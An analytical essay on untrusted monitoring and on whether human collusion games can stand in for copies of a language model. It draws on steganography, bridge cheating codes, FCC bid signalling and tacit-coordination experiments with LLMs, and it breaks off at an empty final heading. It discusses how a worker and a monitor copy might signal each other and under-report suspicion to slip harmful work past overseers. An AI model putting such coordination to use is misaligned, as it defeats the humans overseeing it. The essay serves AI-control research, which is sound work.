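# Hidden signalling between copies of a language model, and why human players cannot stand in for them

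## Why people are used to play AI systems, and what colluding copies would have to do

Two AI systems collude when they cooperate against the interest of whoever oversees them. A company that uses a language model to write software may get back more code than its engineers have time to check, and one remedy is to have another model, often a copy of the first, read it before they do. One way to study whether the two could collude unnoticed is to put people in both roles, reward them for getting something harmful past an overseer, and count how often they succeed. We can learn something about people from such a game, but it is less clear what we can learn about copies of a language model, because two copies have things in common that no two people have.

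A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token that could come next, and the software picks one, usually with some randomness. The probabilities depend on the model's context, which is the text in front of it, and on its weights, which are numbers set by training that stay the same between uses. An instance, or copy, is one running session of the model, and a developer can run thousands at once. All instances have the same weights, but each has its own context, and text in one context reaches another only if someone passes it along. In untrusted monitoring, a model that might be misaligned (that is, might pursue aims its developers never intended) checks the work of another model, often a copy of itself.

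### The prisoners' problem

The standard picture of hidden signalling comes from cryptography. Gustavus Simmons, of Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, posed it in 1983 as a problem about two prisoners. They are accomplices about to be locked in cells far apart, where they can communicate only by letter. The warden's trustees carry the letters, and the warden reads every one. He suspects that the two want to plan an escape, but he allows the letters because he hopes to deceive one of them with a forged or altered letter. He requires that every letter be open to him and appear harmless. The prisoners accept because they cannot plan an escape without letters. They have to hide their messages from the warden and also check that each letter really comes from the other prisoner.

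In *The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures*, Simmons put the hidden message into the part of the letter that proves who wrote it. Suppose a letter carries *m* bits of readable content and *r* bits of authentication, so that a forger who guesses at the authentication succeeds about once in 2^*r* tries. The prisoners can use *l* of those *r* bits for the secret, which leaves the readable content unchanged but reduces protection against forgery to *r* − *l* bits. With 20 bits of authentication, a forger has roughly one chance in a million; if the prisoners use five of those bits for the secret, he has one in 32,768. Hiding more bits makes each prisoner less sure that the other wrote the letter. The letter still looks normal to the warden, and Simmons showed that, under quite reasonable conditions, detecting that the channel exists can be as hard as breaking the underlying cryptographic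 algorithm.

Encryption alone would not have helped the prisoners, because an encrypted letter conceals its content but shows that there is something to conceal. A warden who finds one can punish both prisoners without reading it. Steganography hides a message inside an ordinary-looking one so that its presence goes unnoticed. A warden who fears this can alter the wording of the letters as well as read them. In the Second World War, American postal censors reworded telegrams in case the wording itself meant something. One of them changed "father is dead" to "father is deceased", and someone wrote back to ask whether father was dead or deceased.

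In the AI version, the prisoners are two instances of one model, a worker and a monitor, and the warden is the people who oversee them. The worker does a task and slips something harmful into it. The monitor reads the result and reports how suspicious it looks. For the two to collude, the worker has to leave a mark that honest work seldom contains, and the monitor has to recognise it and report less suspicion than the work deserves. The overseers have to miss both the mark and the leniency, despite any other checks they run. If the monitor passed everything, the overseers could soon catch it by showing it bad work they had written themselves. The monitor therefore has to distinguish its partner's bad work from everyone else's, including the overseers' own.

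Simmons's accomplices knew each other before the arrest and had time to agree on a scheme, but the worker and the monitor have never communicated. A convention is a shared rule that links signals to meanings. Unless someone lets the two instances write to each other first, any convention they use has to come from what both already have, which is mostly their weights.

### Why researchers put people in the models' place

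A human stand-in is a person who plays the part of an AI system in an experiment. Irving and Askell (2019), writing from the AI company OpenAI, made the general case for the method in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*. Their example was debate, a scheme in which two AI systems argue for different answers to a question and a human judge, who may not have been able to settle it alone, picks the winner. Developers would train the systems to win, in the hope that honesty is the winning strategy because an opponent can expose a lie. Whether it is depends on how well people judge, and in 2019 researchers could not test that with machines because no AI system could debate well enough in ordinary language. Irving and Askell proposed that two people debate before a human judge, so that researchers could learn how to run debates well, and that AI systems replace the debaters once they were capable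 enough. They called this a variant of the "Wizard of Oz" technique, in which a person secretly plays the machine, except that here everyone would know the debaters were people.

The human debaters were a means of studying the judge. The judge in the real scheme would also be human, so only the debaters were substitutes. "The algorithms may change; humans will not," Irving and Askell wrote. In a game about collusion, however, people stand in for the colluders, whose behaviour the experiment is meant to measure. The argument for using human substitutes worked well for studying judges, but it does not automatically apply to studying colluders.

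Irving and Askell acknowledged that human players have limits even for their own case. They wanted to know whether honesty beats the best available lying, but an experiment with randomly chosen debaters might find honesty ahead only because none of them had learned to lie well. Practice and selection help, but there may still be a better strategy that no player found. Human liars also have tells, such as tone of voice or the extra time it takes to make something up. In a game that OpenAI built, two debaters argued over whether a picture showed a cat or a dog, and the judge could see only one or two pixels. A judge could ruin the game by asking each side to spend fifteen seconds naming as many details as possible. The honest player listed them easily and the liar was likely to stumble, but that result doesn't apply to a machine that can invent details as fast as it can report them. People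 may also lie badly because they dislike lying or haven't practiced it, and experts in a subject may have experience only in trying to tell the truth about it.

Most of these faults make an experiment more likely to pass a scheme that does not work, which was Irving and Askell's main worry. They expected comparisons between two forms of debate to hold up better than absolute verdicts, and they thought a negative result might be easier to believe than a positive one. This last point applies well to collusion. If people get a signal past an overseer, at least one such signal exists, and a model might find it too. Their failure, however, could mean either that the overseer is good or that the players are poor, and counting failures does not distinguish the two.

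The method did produce results. A team at OpenAI took up the call the same year, and *Writeup: Progress on AI Safety via Debate* (Barnes, Christiano and colleagues) describes work from the second half of 2019 on how evaluators could get correct answers from experts in subjects the evaluators did not know. Human debaters in this line of work exposed a weakness. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) reports that a dishonest debater arguing over physics puzzles could build an argument with so many parts that both sides knew it was wrong but neither could say with confidence where. Human stand-ins are well suited to this kind of finding, since one example was enough to show that the trick was possible.

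Michael and colleagues then ran a larger experiment at New York University, with people standing in for "future, powerful AI systems". They recruited 19 participants, 12 of them undergraduates from the university's debate team. Two debaters read a science fiction story that the judge had not seen. One argued for the right answer to a question about it and the other for a wrong answer, and both could show the judge short verified quotations. Judges chose the right answer 84 per cent of the time, compared with 74 per cent when they heard only a single adviser, who argued for the wrong answer half the time. When GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model that year, took the speaking roles, judges were right 78 per cent of the time with debate and 80 per cent with a single adviser, so debate no longer had an advantage.

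Human advisers with the wrong answer deceived the judge in 40 per cent of cases, compared with 13 per cent for GPT-4. Competitive debaters were therefore a better match than GPT-4 for the skilled deception feared in later systems. Michael and colleagues suspected that GPT-4 did worse partly because it was trained to be helpful and honest. They also acknowledged that their judges might have scored well partly because the human liars missed strong strategies or gave up too early. Even people may therefore have been too weak at deception to stand in for later systems.

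The original reason for using people no longer holds. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) compared AI systems with laypeople, professional canvassers, world championship debaters and the winners of a persuasion tournament, over 18,978 conversations. The AI systems persuaded more reliably than the experts, even when the experts chose their issues, prepared in advance and stood to win £1,000. After coaching, the experts could match an AI that the researchers limited to human speed and message length. Much of the gap therefore came from how much information the AI could produce and how quickly, which even a talented human stand-in cannot reproduce.

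People and language models are also not interchangeable as judges of a debate. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 argue both sides of questions about little-known technology. Human judges went from 41.3 per cent correct before the debate to 57.6 per cent after it. Weaker language models made no comparable gain in most settings. GPT-5.2 rose from about 85 to 90 per cent, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from about 85 to 79, though that drop was not statistically significant at the usual threshold. These two models started much higher than the people did and had less room to improve, which makes the comparison harder to interpret. Still, a researcher who had tested only people would have formed the wrong expectation about the models, and testing only models would have made debate look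 less useful than it was for people.

Both debaters in that experiment were instances of one model, an arrangement Michael and colleagues had suggested as a way to even out differences in skill. To counter a side effect of this arrangement, Carro and colleagues required each debater to keep to a fixed general stance. They expected that models trained to be truthful might otherwise drift towards a shared position and put the same content in different words. Such drift is not collusion, because neither debater is hiding anything, but two students who both want to win a debate would probably not need a rule to prevent it. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) lists as a limitation that simple debate works only if both debaters really oppose each other.

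Human red teams, people who attack a system to find its weak points, have also played colluding models, and a small model caught their signals fairly well. One good reason to use people, even when capable models are available, is that experimenters can pay them to try their hardest. A model whose developers trained it to be honest may play a conspirator half-heartedly, much as GPT-4 seems to have played the liar, and a model that really was inclined to collude would have reason to do badly in a test.

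### The inference from a human game

Suppose, then, that the people have done their worst and the overseer has caught them. The argument from there to AI systems runs roughly as follows:

1. People who tried to collude under a certain form of oversight could not do so unnoticed.
2. The models in question are about as able as those people.
3. Two pairs of players who are about equally able will do about equally well at colluding unnoticed.
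4. So the models could not collude unnoticed either.

Step 1 is a matter of measurement, and test scores have some bearing on step 2. The argument depends almost entirely on step 3, which people are least likely to state. "Able" in step 2 usually refers to things one player does alone, such as writing a program or working through a proof. Collusion takes two players and depends on what they have in common, so two brilliant strangers might fail at it where less able twins would succeed.

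For step 3 to hold, the human players and the models would have to be alike in at least four respects: their knowledge of word statistics, the conventions they share, their trust in their partners, and how many of them there are. A mismatch in any of these could make the human result too reassuring or too alarming. Irving and Askell's worry about debate covers only the first error, so readers might overlook the second.

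**Word statistics.** To hide a signal, the sender has to write something an innocent writer would have written, and so needs to know how common each turn of phrase is. People have a rough sense of this, but a language model computes the probabilities as it writes, which suggests that human players understate what a model could do. However, the model may not be able to use those probabilities deliberately when choosing its words, and a good deal of routine text leaves little choice of wording. The checker may also be a language model, with much the same knowledge of what normal text looks like.

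Two people playing a collusion game share a language, some culture, and whatever they agreed beforehand if the rules let them talk. Two copies of a model share identical weights, with every habit and association learned in training. If asked separately to settle on a rule, the copies might choose the same one far more often than two people would. But they might not, because the worker has a programming task in its context while the monitor has instructions for grading one, and the same weights can give different results in different contexts. Human players who had an hour to plan together have an advantage that the copies lack, so a game that allows this could overstate the danger. Overseers can also run a third copy of the model to see how it interprets a message, which they could not do with a human player. How much that helps depends on whether the third copy reports its interpretation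 honestly.

In a game, the experimenter tells each player who the partner is and pays both for a joint success. A monitor can't be sure whether a mark comes from a copy of itself or from overseers who planted it to see what would happen, which is the forgery that Simmons's warden had in mind. A cautious monitor might therefore do nothing where a human partner would go along. But a monitor might also go along where a person would not, because a copy has more grounds than a stranger to expect its counterpart to reason as it does. People may also hold back out of scruple or for fear of looking dishonest in front of the experimenter. And a model might not be inclined to collude at all, in which case the game has measured a skill that the model never uses.

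An experiment with people has perhaps a few dozen players and a few hundred rounds, while a developer may run thousands of instances of a model every day. Suppose that an overseer catches 95 per cent of attempts to collude and that the attempts are independent. The chance that at least one of twenty attempts gets through is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64 per cent. A detection rate that looks excellent in the laboratory can therefore be poor protection against copies that need to succeed only once. The overseer is also almost certain to catch at least one of the twenty attempts, which reveals something about every other instance with the same weights, whereas catching one pair of human players reveals very little about the next pair. But the assumption of independence comes from the human case. Different people try different tricks, so their successes and failures average out. Copies may all try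 the same trick, in which case the overseer might stop nearly every attempt or none, depending on whether they can spot it.

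## What people manage when they must signal under observation

A few attempts by people to signal to each other while being watched are well documented. In a laboratory game, strangers had to invent signals from scratch. Top bridge players were accused of using a code they had agreed on beforehand, and companies bidding for radio licences put messages into bids that the government published. Players in a dice experiment hardly needed a signal, but each had to decide whether to trust a partner who could gain by betrayal.

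### Getting a partner to notice

Simmons's prisoners know that any message will be in the letter. A monitor reading a computer program has no such hint, so it has to notice that an odd variable name carries a message before it can work out what the message is. Scott-Phillips, Kirby and Ritchie (2009), in *Signalling signalhood and the emergence of communication*, built the Embodied Communication Game around this problem. Earlier experiments had mostly avoided it by giving players a channel that everyone knew was for messages, or by telling them in advance who would send and who would receive. In *The Psychologist*, Scott-Phillips gave the example of someone who tilts a coffee cup to ask for more, and who has to tilt it in a way that shows it is a request. A glance can show this face to face, but players of the game cannot exchange glances.

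Two players who never meet sit at networked computers. Each moves a stick figure around their own box of four squares, which are randomly coloured red, blue, green or yellow each round. Both players see both figures move, but each sees the colours of only their own box. They score a point if they end the round on the same colour, which is always possible because the boxes share at least one. The figures jump from the centre of one square to the centre of another, so players can't trace letters. A pair's result is its longest unbroken run of points, so playing many rounds and hoping for luck doesn't help much. Each player has to use the same movements both to get around the box and to tell the other player where they are going.

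Twelve pairs played for 40 minutes after a short warm-up and completed about 207 rounds on average. Seven pairs managed to communicate, with best runs of 14 to 83 points. The other five never scored more than 7 in a row. That is a high failure rate for adults who were all fluent in a language and had nobody trying to stop them from communicating.

Five of the seven successful pairs developed signals in much the same way. At first both players simply headed for one colour, say red, whenever they had it. Without communication, this can't produce a long run, because both boxes contain red in only about half the rounds. Eventually a player with no red square made a pointless movement instead, such as running back and forth along one side of the box. The partner, who expected a direct move to red, took this to mean "no red". The two then tried other colours until they settled on one, perhaps blue,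 and from then on the movement meant blue. Signals for the remaining two colours followed easily. Players could then suggest a colour, learn that their partner lacked it and suggest another. The earlier pairs reached this stage, the better they scored. In the other two successful pairs, one player made up a whole code alone and kept using it until the partner understood it.

Scott-Phillips and colleagues then removed the first step for another twelve pairs. Without telling the players, they made sure that a colour on which a pair had just scored was never available to both players in the next round. Any finished code would have worked as well as before, but always heading for red would not, and only two of the twelve pairs learned to communicate.

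Across both versions, someone tried to signal in 17 of the 24 pairs. The partner recognised the attempt in all six pairs that already had a default colour, but in only three of the eleven that did not. The numbers are small, but the difference is large. It suggests that people can invent signals easily but have more trouble getting them recognised, since a partner notices an unusual movement only if they know what the usual one would have been.

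Copies of a model start with the same picture of what an ordinary program or answer looks like, so they might not need much of the negotiation that took up the human players' time. Even players who were strangers shared a little at the start, since they chose red as their first colour more often than chance would predict. Red was a weak focal point, an option that people who cannot talk to each other tend to choose because it stands out. Blythe and Scott-Phillips (2014), in *Simulating the Real Origins of Communication*, argued that humans, and probably only humans, can show that they intend to communicate. They compared people with other organisms, so their claim doesn't settle what a language model can do.

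The game also has no warden. Running back and forth gets a partner's attention because it serves no other purpose, and it would get a warden's attention for the same reason. Seven out of twelve therefore measures what strangers can do in 40 minutes when they don't have to hide. They would probably do worse if a suspicious warden were watching, though they would surely do better with a week to practise or an hour to talk beforehand.

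### Codes agreed before play

Bridge shows what people can do when they agree on signals in advance. Two partners sit opposite each other, each with thirteen cards that the other cannot see. They may exchange information only through their bids and the cards they play, and they must explain to their opponents what their bids mean. A pair that wants to cheat has often played together for years and can agree on a private code at home, so neither partner has to wonder whether the other will notice a signal.

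At the 1965 world bridge championship in Buenos Aires, other players and a journalist accused the British pair Terence Reese and Boris Schapiro of signalling how many hearts they had by the number of fingers they showed when holding their cards. The accusers had written down the number of fingers they saw during play and later compared their notes with the records of the cards dealt. The World Bridge Federation found the pair guilty. A British inquiry heard the evidence again, required proof beyond reasonable doubt, and acquitted them in 1966.

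If the accusation was right, the code carried very little information. Entropy is the average uncertainty of a choice, measured in bits, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question with equally likely answers. The number of hearts in a random hand has an entropy of about 2.5 bits. The codes alleged fifty years later carried even less. By then, organisers of top events had put a screen across the table so that partners could not watch each other's faces and hands, but cards and equipment still had to pass from one side to the other.

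In 2015 the Norwegian player Boye Brogeland publicly accused his former teammates Lotan Fisher and Ron Schwartz, of Israel, of cheating. Players who studied video of their matches concluded that the pair showed each other which suit to lead by where they placed the board, the flat holder that carries the cards to the table. A choice among four suits is two bits. Soon afterwards Maaijke Mevius, an amateur player in the Netherlands, noticed in videos that Fulvio Fantoni and Claudio Nunes, then among the highest-ranked players in the world, laid some cards on the table upright and others sideways. The direction seemed to match whether the player held a high honour in that suit, which is one bit. The European Bridge League banned both pairs. In 2018 the Court of Arbitration for Sport overturned the ban on Fantoni and Nunes because it did not find the evidence strong enough.

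One bit can greatly help an expert choose which card to play. It is also hard to notice, because a card lying sideways doesn't look suspicious. But a fixed code becomes visible through repetition. If the card's direction had nothing to do with the hand and matched the supposed code half the time by luck, the chance of twenty matches in twenty hands would be 1 in 2^20, or about one in a million. This calculation is valid only if the analyst settled on the code first and then tested it on fresh hands. Anyone who looks through enough gestures in enough videos will find one that happens to fit, which is one reason statistical evidence of cheating is easy to dispute.

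The bridge partners chose to keep their codes small, and the codes lasted as long as they did because the partners had agreed on everything in private. Human players who are allowed to plan together before a collusion game have the same advantage.

### Messages in the last digits of a bid

Bidders in a United States spectrum auction signalled to each other without any private agreement, using the auction's market numbers as a shared code. Between August 1996 and January 1997, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) sold 1,479 licences for mobile telephone services, three in each of 493 numbered markets. Bidding stayed open on all the licences at once, and after each round the FCC published every bid and the bidder's name. Companies bid in whole dollars, often hundreds of thousands or millions, so the last three digits hardly affected the price. Some companies used those digits to give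 the number of a market.

*Collusive Bidding in the FCC Spectrum Auctions* (Cramton and Schwartz, 1999) describes a contest between two companies, USWest and McLeod, over Rochester, Minnesota (market 378). They had been outbidding each other there for several rounds. In round 59, USWest bid $313,378, a figure ending in Rochester's market number, for Waterloo, Iowa, where McLeod had held the highest bid since round 24. McLeod had to pay $58,000 more than its earlier bid to take Waterloo back. It bid on Rochester once more, and USWest responded by bidding $62,378 for Marshalltown, another of McLeod's markets. McLeod then stopped bidding on Rochester.

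The digits identified only one of 493 markets, which takes about nine bits, more than any of the bridge codes but far too few for a sentence. McLeod could work out the rest from the situation. Its rival had bid on Waterloo just when the two were fighting over Rochester, which suggested that the bid was a punishment and would stop if McLeod gave up Rochester. The Department of Justice's *United States v. Omnipoint Corp.; United States v. 21st Century Bidding Corp* (1998) describes a similar exchange over Toledo, Ohio, market 444. Omnipoint bid $513,444 for Lancaster and $67,444 for Salisbury, both of which its rival NextWave wanted. It withdrew the two bids, then made them again for $1,000 less, with the same last digits. NextWave took both markets back and stopped bidding for Toledo, although, according to the government's lawyers, it was willing to pay more than Omnipoint's winning bid.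 Omnipoint settled the case without a trial or any admission.

Since the market numbers were public, every bidder could read the messages, but so could the FCC and the Justice Department, and both noticed the practice while the auction was running. The trade publication RCR Wireless reported a complaint from High Plains Wireless, which had been competing with Mercury PCS for Lubbock, Texas. High Plains said Mercury drove it out of Lubbock partly by ending bids in 264, Lubbock's number. High Plains did stop bidding there, so the signal seems to have worked, but it later went to the authorities. RCR Wireless's *Mercury to Fight $650,000 Fine from FCC in Bid-Signaling Case* reported that the FCC fined Mercury $650,000, or $50,000 for each improper signal, and that Mercury contested the fine.

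To find out how common this was, Cramton and Schwartz used a program to search all 23,157 bids for ones that looked like retaliation, then checked the candidates by hand and found 37 episodes. Only six of the 153 bidders signalled regularly, but those six won about 40 per cent of the spectrum, measured by the population it covered. On two of the three blocks of licences they paid $2.52 per person covered, while everyone else paid $4.34. Part of that gap comes from Sprint, which did not signal and paid unusually high prices; without Sprint, the others paid $3.58. On the third block, where competition was stronger, the two groups paid almost the same. Cramton and Schwartz call their evidence circumstantial, and bidders that signal may also be better at bidding in other ways.

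The FCC stopped letting bidders choose the digits of their bids. *Auction Design and Tacit Collusion in FCC Spectrum Auctions* (Bajari and Yeo, 2008) describes the new rule, click-box bidding, under which bidders choose from a short menu of amounts that the FCC has calculated. In two later auctions the menu had nine entries, so a choice could still carry about three bits. But choosing anything above the lowest entry now raises the bid by a tenth or more, whereas the old code had cost at most $999.

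This stopped the code but not the signalling. In Cramton and Schwartz's count, the bidder who signalled got the licence in 12 of the 23 episodes with coded digits and in 7 of the 14 without them, so the digits do not seem to have made much difference. Their criteria excluded some uncoded bids that may have worked very quickly, so the two rates are only roughly comparable. AT&T used a code early in the auction and later retaliated without one, possibly because it had more to lose if the FCC noticed. Bajari and Yeo describe a case from 2006, years after click-box bidding became the rule, in which Cavalier Wireless outbid T-Mobile in Hawaii. T-Mobile immediately retook Hawaii and also outbid Cavalier in Columbia, Missouri, where it placed no other bid in the whole auction. Cavalier retook Columbia and never bid on Hawaii again. For an auction in 2008 the FCC also hid the bidders' names, which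 makes it hard to know whom to punish. Bajari and Yeo found signs that the rule changes together had limited collusion, but the auctions they compared also differed in other ways.

An overseer who shuts one carrier therefore learns little about the next one. People are good at finding substitutes, and the bidders did it under real rules with lawyers watching, so a collusion game with human players is a good way to discover carriers that nobody had thought of. It is much less certain that copies of a model would make the same switch, and both make it at the same moment. The bidders had hundreds of rounds to see whether a rival had understood, while a worker and a monitor may get a single exchange.

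### Partners who may betray each other

High Plains gave way to Mercury's signal and then reported it. Anyone who proposes a dishonest arrangement runs this risk. The people most willing to join in a fraud may also be the most likely to cheat their partners, a problem the sociologist Diego Gambetta called the villain's paradox. Andrighetto, Angelovski and colleagues (2025), in *Trust and trustworthiness in the villain's dilemma*, turned the paradox into a game that 378 students in Rome played for 30 rounds in fixed groups of six.

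In each round a player can stay out and receive 2 units of money, or go in and try to find a partner. The first player of a pair rolls a die in private and reports a number, which may be a lie. The second player sees that number, rolls another die and reports a number too. If the reports match, each player receives that many units. If the second player reports exactly one less than the first, the second player receives the sum of both numbers and the first gets nothing. With any other combination, neither player receives anything.

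Two players who trust each other can both report six and earn 6 units each at the experimenters' expense. But once the first player has reported six, the second can report five and take 11. A first player who expects this will report one, the only number the second cannot undercut, and both will earn 1 unit, less than if they had stayed out. Two honest players would earn about 1.07 units each on average. Selfish players who think it through will therefore stay out, and so will honest ones. Players gain by going in only if their partner will lie to the experimenters but won't undercut them.

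The students went in anyway in more than 80 per cent of their decisions. The outcome then depended on how much they knew about one another. Some learned only the number their current partner had reported in the previous round. Others also learned which member of the group that partner was. The rest saw the previous reports of everyone who had played, with each player identified by a shape.

| | Partner's last report only | Partner's last report and identity | Everyone's last reports and identities |
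|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions to go in | 84.0% | 81.9% | 93.7% |
| First player reports six | 21.6% | 26.1% | 52.5% |
| Second player matches a six | 41.7% | 44.7% | 73.9% |
| Second player answers a six with a five | 40.3% | 43.9% | 25.1% |
| Pairs that both report six | 9.0% | 11.7% | 38.8% |

When players knew little about each other, a first player who reported six was about as likely to be betrayed as rewarded. Even so, reporting six returned an average of 6 × 0.417, or about 2.5 units, more than the 2 units for staying out. First players still reported six only slightly more often than the one time in six expected from honest reports. They therefore seem to have been more distrustful than the betrayal rate justified. This comparison is rough because some of those sixes were honest rolls.

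Public records helped a great deal, even before there was much of a record to consult. In the first round, 17.7 per cent of pairs in the public version both reported six, compared with 4 to 6 per cent in the other versions. By chance, the public version had more students with experience of such experiments, and they had also lied more when they rolled dice alone. Andrighetto and colleagues checked whether this could explain the difference and concluded that it did not. Even with public records, about a quarter of first players who reported six were betrayed.

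The experiment also supports Gambetta's paradox. Before the game, each student had rolled a die alone ten times for money, and nobody could check the results. Students who had reported higher numbers were no more likely to enter the joint game, but they were more likely to betray a partner once there, by about 5.6 percentage points for each extra point in their average report. It is harder to tell whether having a partner made people more dishonest overall. In the two versions with little information, second players reported fewer sixes than they had alone, but a second player who answers a six with a five may well be lying to two parties at once.

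The record that helped students trust one another would also have exposed their dishonesty to an overseer. First players in the public version reported a six more than half the time, far more often than a fair die lands on six. The experimenters did not punish anyone, so students could safely build a reputation for dishonesty. Colluders under a real overseer would have to earn each other's trust through a history that the overseer could not read. That is much harder, and the difficulty may be a large part of what keeps people honest in pairs.

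Copies of a model might not have this problem. The second player betrays the first because only one of them gets the money, and two instances that want the same outcome in the world lack that reason to betray each other. But identical weights do not guarantee that they want the same outcome. If each instance cares about its own score, or if the monitor earns approval by reporting the worker, their interests conflict as the students' did. An experimenter can remove this conflict between two people by paying them only when both succeed.

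## Matching answers without talking: people and language models on the same questions

The students in Rome could betray each other because betrayal benefited one partner and hurt the other. In a matching game, both players earn the same reward if they give the same answer and nothing if they don't, so neither gains by cheating the other. They cannot talk, and no overseer tries to stop them. To collude without ever having communicated, a worker and a monitor would have to, among other things, settle on the same choice, and the game isolates that step. Researchers have run such games with both people and language models, sometimes using the same questions.

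### How people find the same answer

Suppose two people each choose a number between 1 and 100 and win a prize only if their numbers match. Players who chose at random would win one time in a hundred. People do better because they often choose 1, 50 or 100. Every match wins the same prize, but these numbers stand out. The American economist Thomas Schelling described such focal points in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). In his simplest example, two people win if both call heads or both call tails, and they usually succeed by calling heads. Schelling argued that an option needs no merit of its own to guide the players, as long as each expects the other to notice it.

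Mehta, Starmer and Sugden (1994), in *The Nature of Salience*, compared what people chose when nothing depended on matching with what they chose when they were paid to match. They distinguish three ways two people can reach the same answer. In primary salience, the same option comes to mind first for both. In secondary salience, a player chooses what they expect to come to the other's mind. In Schelling salience, a player looks for a rule that singles out one option and that the other player would probably think of too. Someone asked to name any date might name their own birthday, but to match a stranger they would do better to name 1 January, even if it means nothing to them.

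*Explaining Focal Points* (Bardsley, Mehta and colleagues, 2010) tested how people reason in such games, with experiments in Amsterdam and Nottingham. Participants answered multiple-choice questions under one of three instructions. Under "pick", they chose an option. Under "guess", they tried to guess the choice of a randomly assigned partner. Under "coordinate", both partners knew they had to choose the same option. If people match more often under "coordinate" than under "pick", the difference comes from thinking about the partner.

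Bardsley and colleagues compared two accounts of that thinking in two experiments. In cognitive hierarchy theory, players reason from shared beliefs about which option people lean towards before reflecting. In team reasoning, a player asks which choice would work best for the pair if both thought the same way. One experiment strongly supported team reasoning and the other supported cognitive hierarchy theory. In *Focal points revisited*, Bardsley and Ule (2017) later tested team reasoning against a simpler explanation, in which each player picks the best reply to a partner who chooses at random. Their results did not fit the simpler explanation.

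Either kind of reasoning might be easier for copies of a model than for people, because when two copies face the same question, each can treat its own first leaning or rule as a good guide to the other's.

### Measuring agreement

The usual measure is the coordination index, the probability that two players drawn at random from a group chose the same option. If *m* of *n* players choose an option, that option contributes *m*(*m* − 1) / *n*(*n* − 1), and the index is the sum over all options. If ten players split 6, 3 and 1 over three options, the index is (6 × 5 + 3 × 2 + 1 × 0) / (10 × 9) = 36/90, or 0.40.

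Matching is easier when there are fewer options, so researchers often multiply the index by the number of options. In the example, this gives a normalised index of 1.2. Players who choose at random score about 1 on average, however many options there are. If all players agree, their score equals the number of options, which is 5 on a five-option question.

### The Amsterdam and Nottingham questions

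Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026), in *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, tested more than 20 language models under all three instructions, using Bardsley and colleagues' 14 questions from Amsterdam and 14 from Nottingham. Each model answered each question 90 times, 30 times with the options in each of three random orders. The main comparison combines seven models with published weights: three versions of Meta's Llama, two of Alibaba's Qwen and two of OpenAI's GPT-oss.

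Under "pick", the models agreed with each other more than people did. Their advantage shrank under "guess" and "coordinate". They remained competitive with people in Amsterdam, but people in Nottingham clearly did better. The gaps were largest on three Nottingham questions.

One question offered Friday lunchtime, Monday morning, Saturday night, Sunday night and Wednesday evening. People who had to match a partner overwhelmingly chose Saturday night, while the models mostly split between two answers. Another offered Colorado, Florida, Louisiana, Nevada and Ontario. People chose Florida, and the models tended to take whichever place was listed first. The third offered champagne, chocolate, money, a trophy or nothing as a prize. People chose money and scored 4.33 out of 5 under "coordinate". The models most often chose chocolate and scored 2.71, slightly less than the 2.80 they scored under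 "pick", when they weren't trying to match anyone.

The habit of taking the first option makes the models' scores harder to interpret. Suppose a model always took the first of five options, and each of the three orders began with a different one. Its 90 answers would split 30, 30 and 30, for a normalised index of about 1.6. That is well above what people scored under "pick" in either city, even though the meaning of the options would have played no part in the model's choices. Two copies of the model would always match if they were given the list in the same order, and never match if their lists began with different options.

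Developers can set GPT-oss to reason at low, medium or high effort before it answers. Aharon and colleagues found no clear improvement in scores at the higher settings, which sometimes made them worse. GPT-oss-120B, the larger of the two versions, often wrote a long justification and then took the first option anyway. Models could also find distinctions that few people would notice. Asked to choose among 1978, 1979, 1980, 1981 and 2000, they frequently chose 1979 because it is the only prime number in the list, whereas people trying to guess a partner's answer mostly chose 2000.

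Changing the prompt did help. The "culture" prompt told the model that it was from Nottingham and that its partner was a person from Nottingham, and asked it to choose with that in mind. The models then chose Saturday night almost every time and scored above 4.6 under all three instructions. The culture prompt made no difference on the question about places. On that question, a prompt that recommended the option most different from the others led the models to choose Ontario, the only place outside the United States. The culture prompt also sometimes misled a model that reasoned at length. At high reasoning effort, GPT-oss-120B often chose 1978, the year Nottingham Forest won the English football league.

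So a short hint can give a group of different models a focal point they would otherwise miss. But every model in the group received the same hint, whereas a worker and a monitor would have to find one in their separate prompts.

#### Models from one family

Models from the same family agreed more than the mixed group did. Aharon and colleagues report normalised scores, averaged over the questions, for three large Llama models combined and two large Qwen models combined:

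| | People | Llama, plain prompt | Qwen, plain prompt | Llama, culture prompt | Qwen, culture prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amsterdam, pick | 1.12 | 2.02 | 1.77 | 2.34 | 2.98 |
| Amsterdam, guess | 1.27 | 1.79 | 1.82 | 2.58 | 3.00 |
| Amsterdam, coordinate | 1.85 | 2.24 | 1.92 | 2.59 | 2.80 |
| Nottingham, pick | 1.20 | 2.21 | 1.99 | 2.48 | 2.47 |
| Nottingham, guess | 1.98 | 2.01 | 2.11 | 2.47 | 2.58 |
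| Nottingham, coordinate | 2.18 | 2.50 | 2.14 | 2.66 | 2.31 |

In these figures for Nottingham, Llama is ahead of people at both guessing and coordinating, and Qwen is slightly ahead at one and slightly behind at the other. These results don't support Aharon and colleagues' statement that people still beat single model families at these tasks. The human lead in Nottingham therefore seems to depend largely on mixing different model families, whereas a worker and a monitor that are copies of each other would come from the same family.

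The table also shows that most of the models' agreement was already present under "pick", and that trying to match added little. In Nottingham, people went from 1.20 under "pick" to 2.18 under "coordinate", while Llama went from 2.21 to 2.50 and Qwen from 1.99 to 2.14.

Even models in the same family are not copies, since Llama 3 and Llama 3.3 have different weights. Most of these models are also well behind current ones. Aharon and colleagues also tested GPT 5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro, but only as a supplement, because they wanted the main analysis to cover models that show their full reasoning.

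Aharon and colleagues drew 50 answers from people, then 50 from a mixture of people and GPT-oss-120B, and compared the scores. In Nottingham, adding the model lowered the normalised index under "coordinate" by 0.87 with the plain prompt and by 0.49 with the culture prompt. People and models can each agree among themselves, but on different answers. If a person played the monitor and a real model played the worker, the pair would therefore probably fail where two copies of the model might succeed.

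### Uniform answers and deliberate matching

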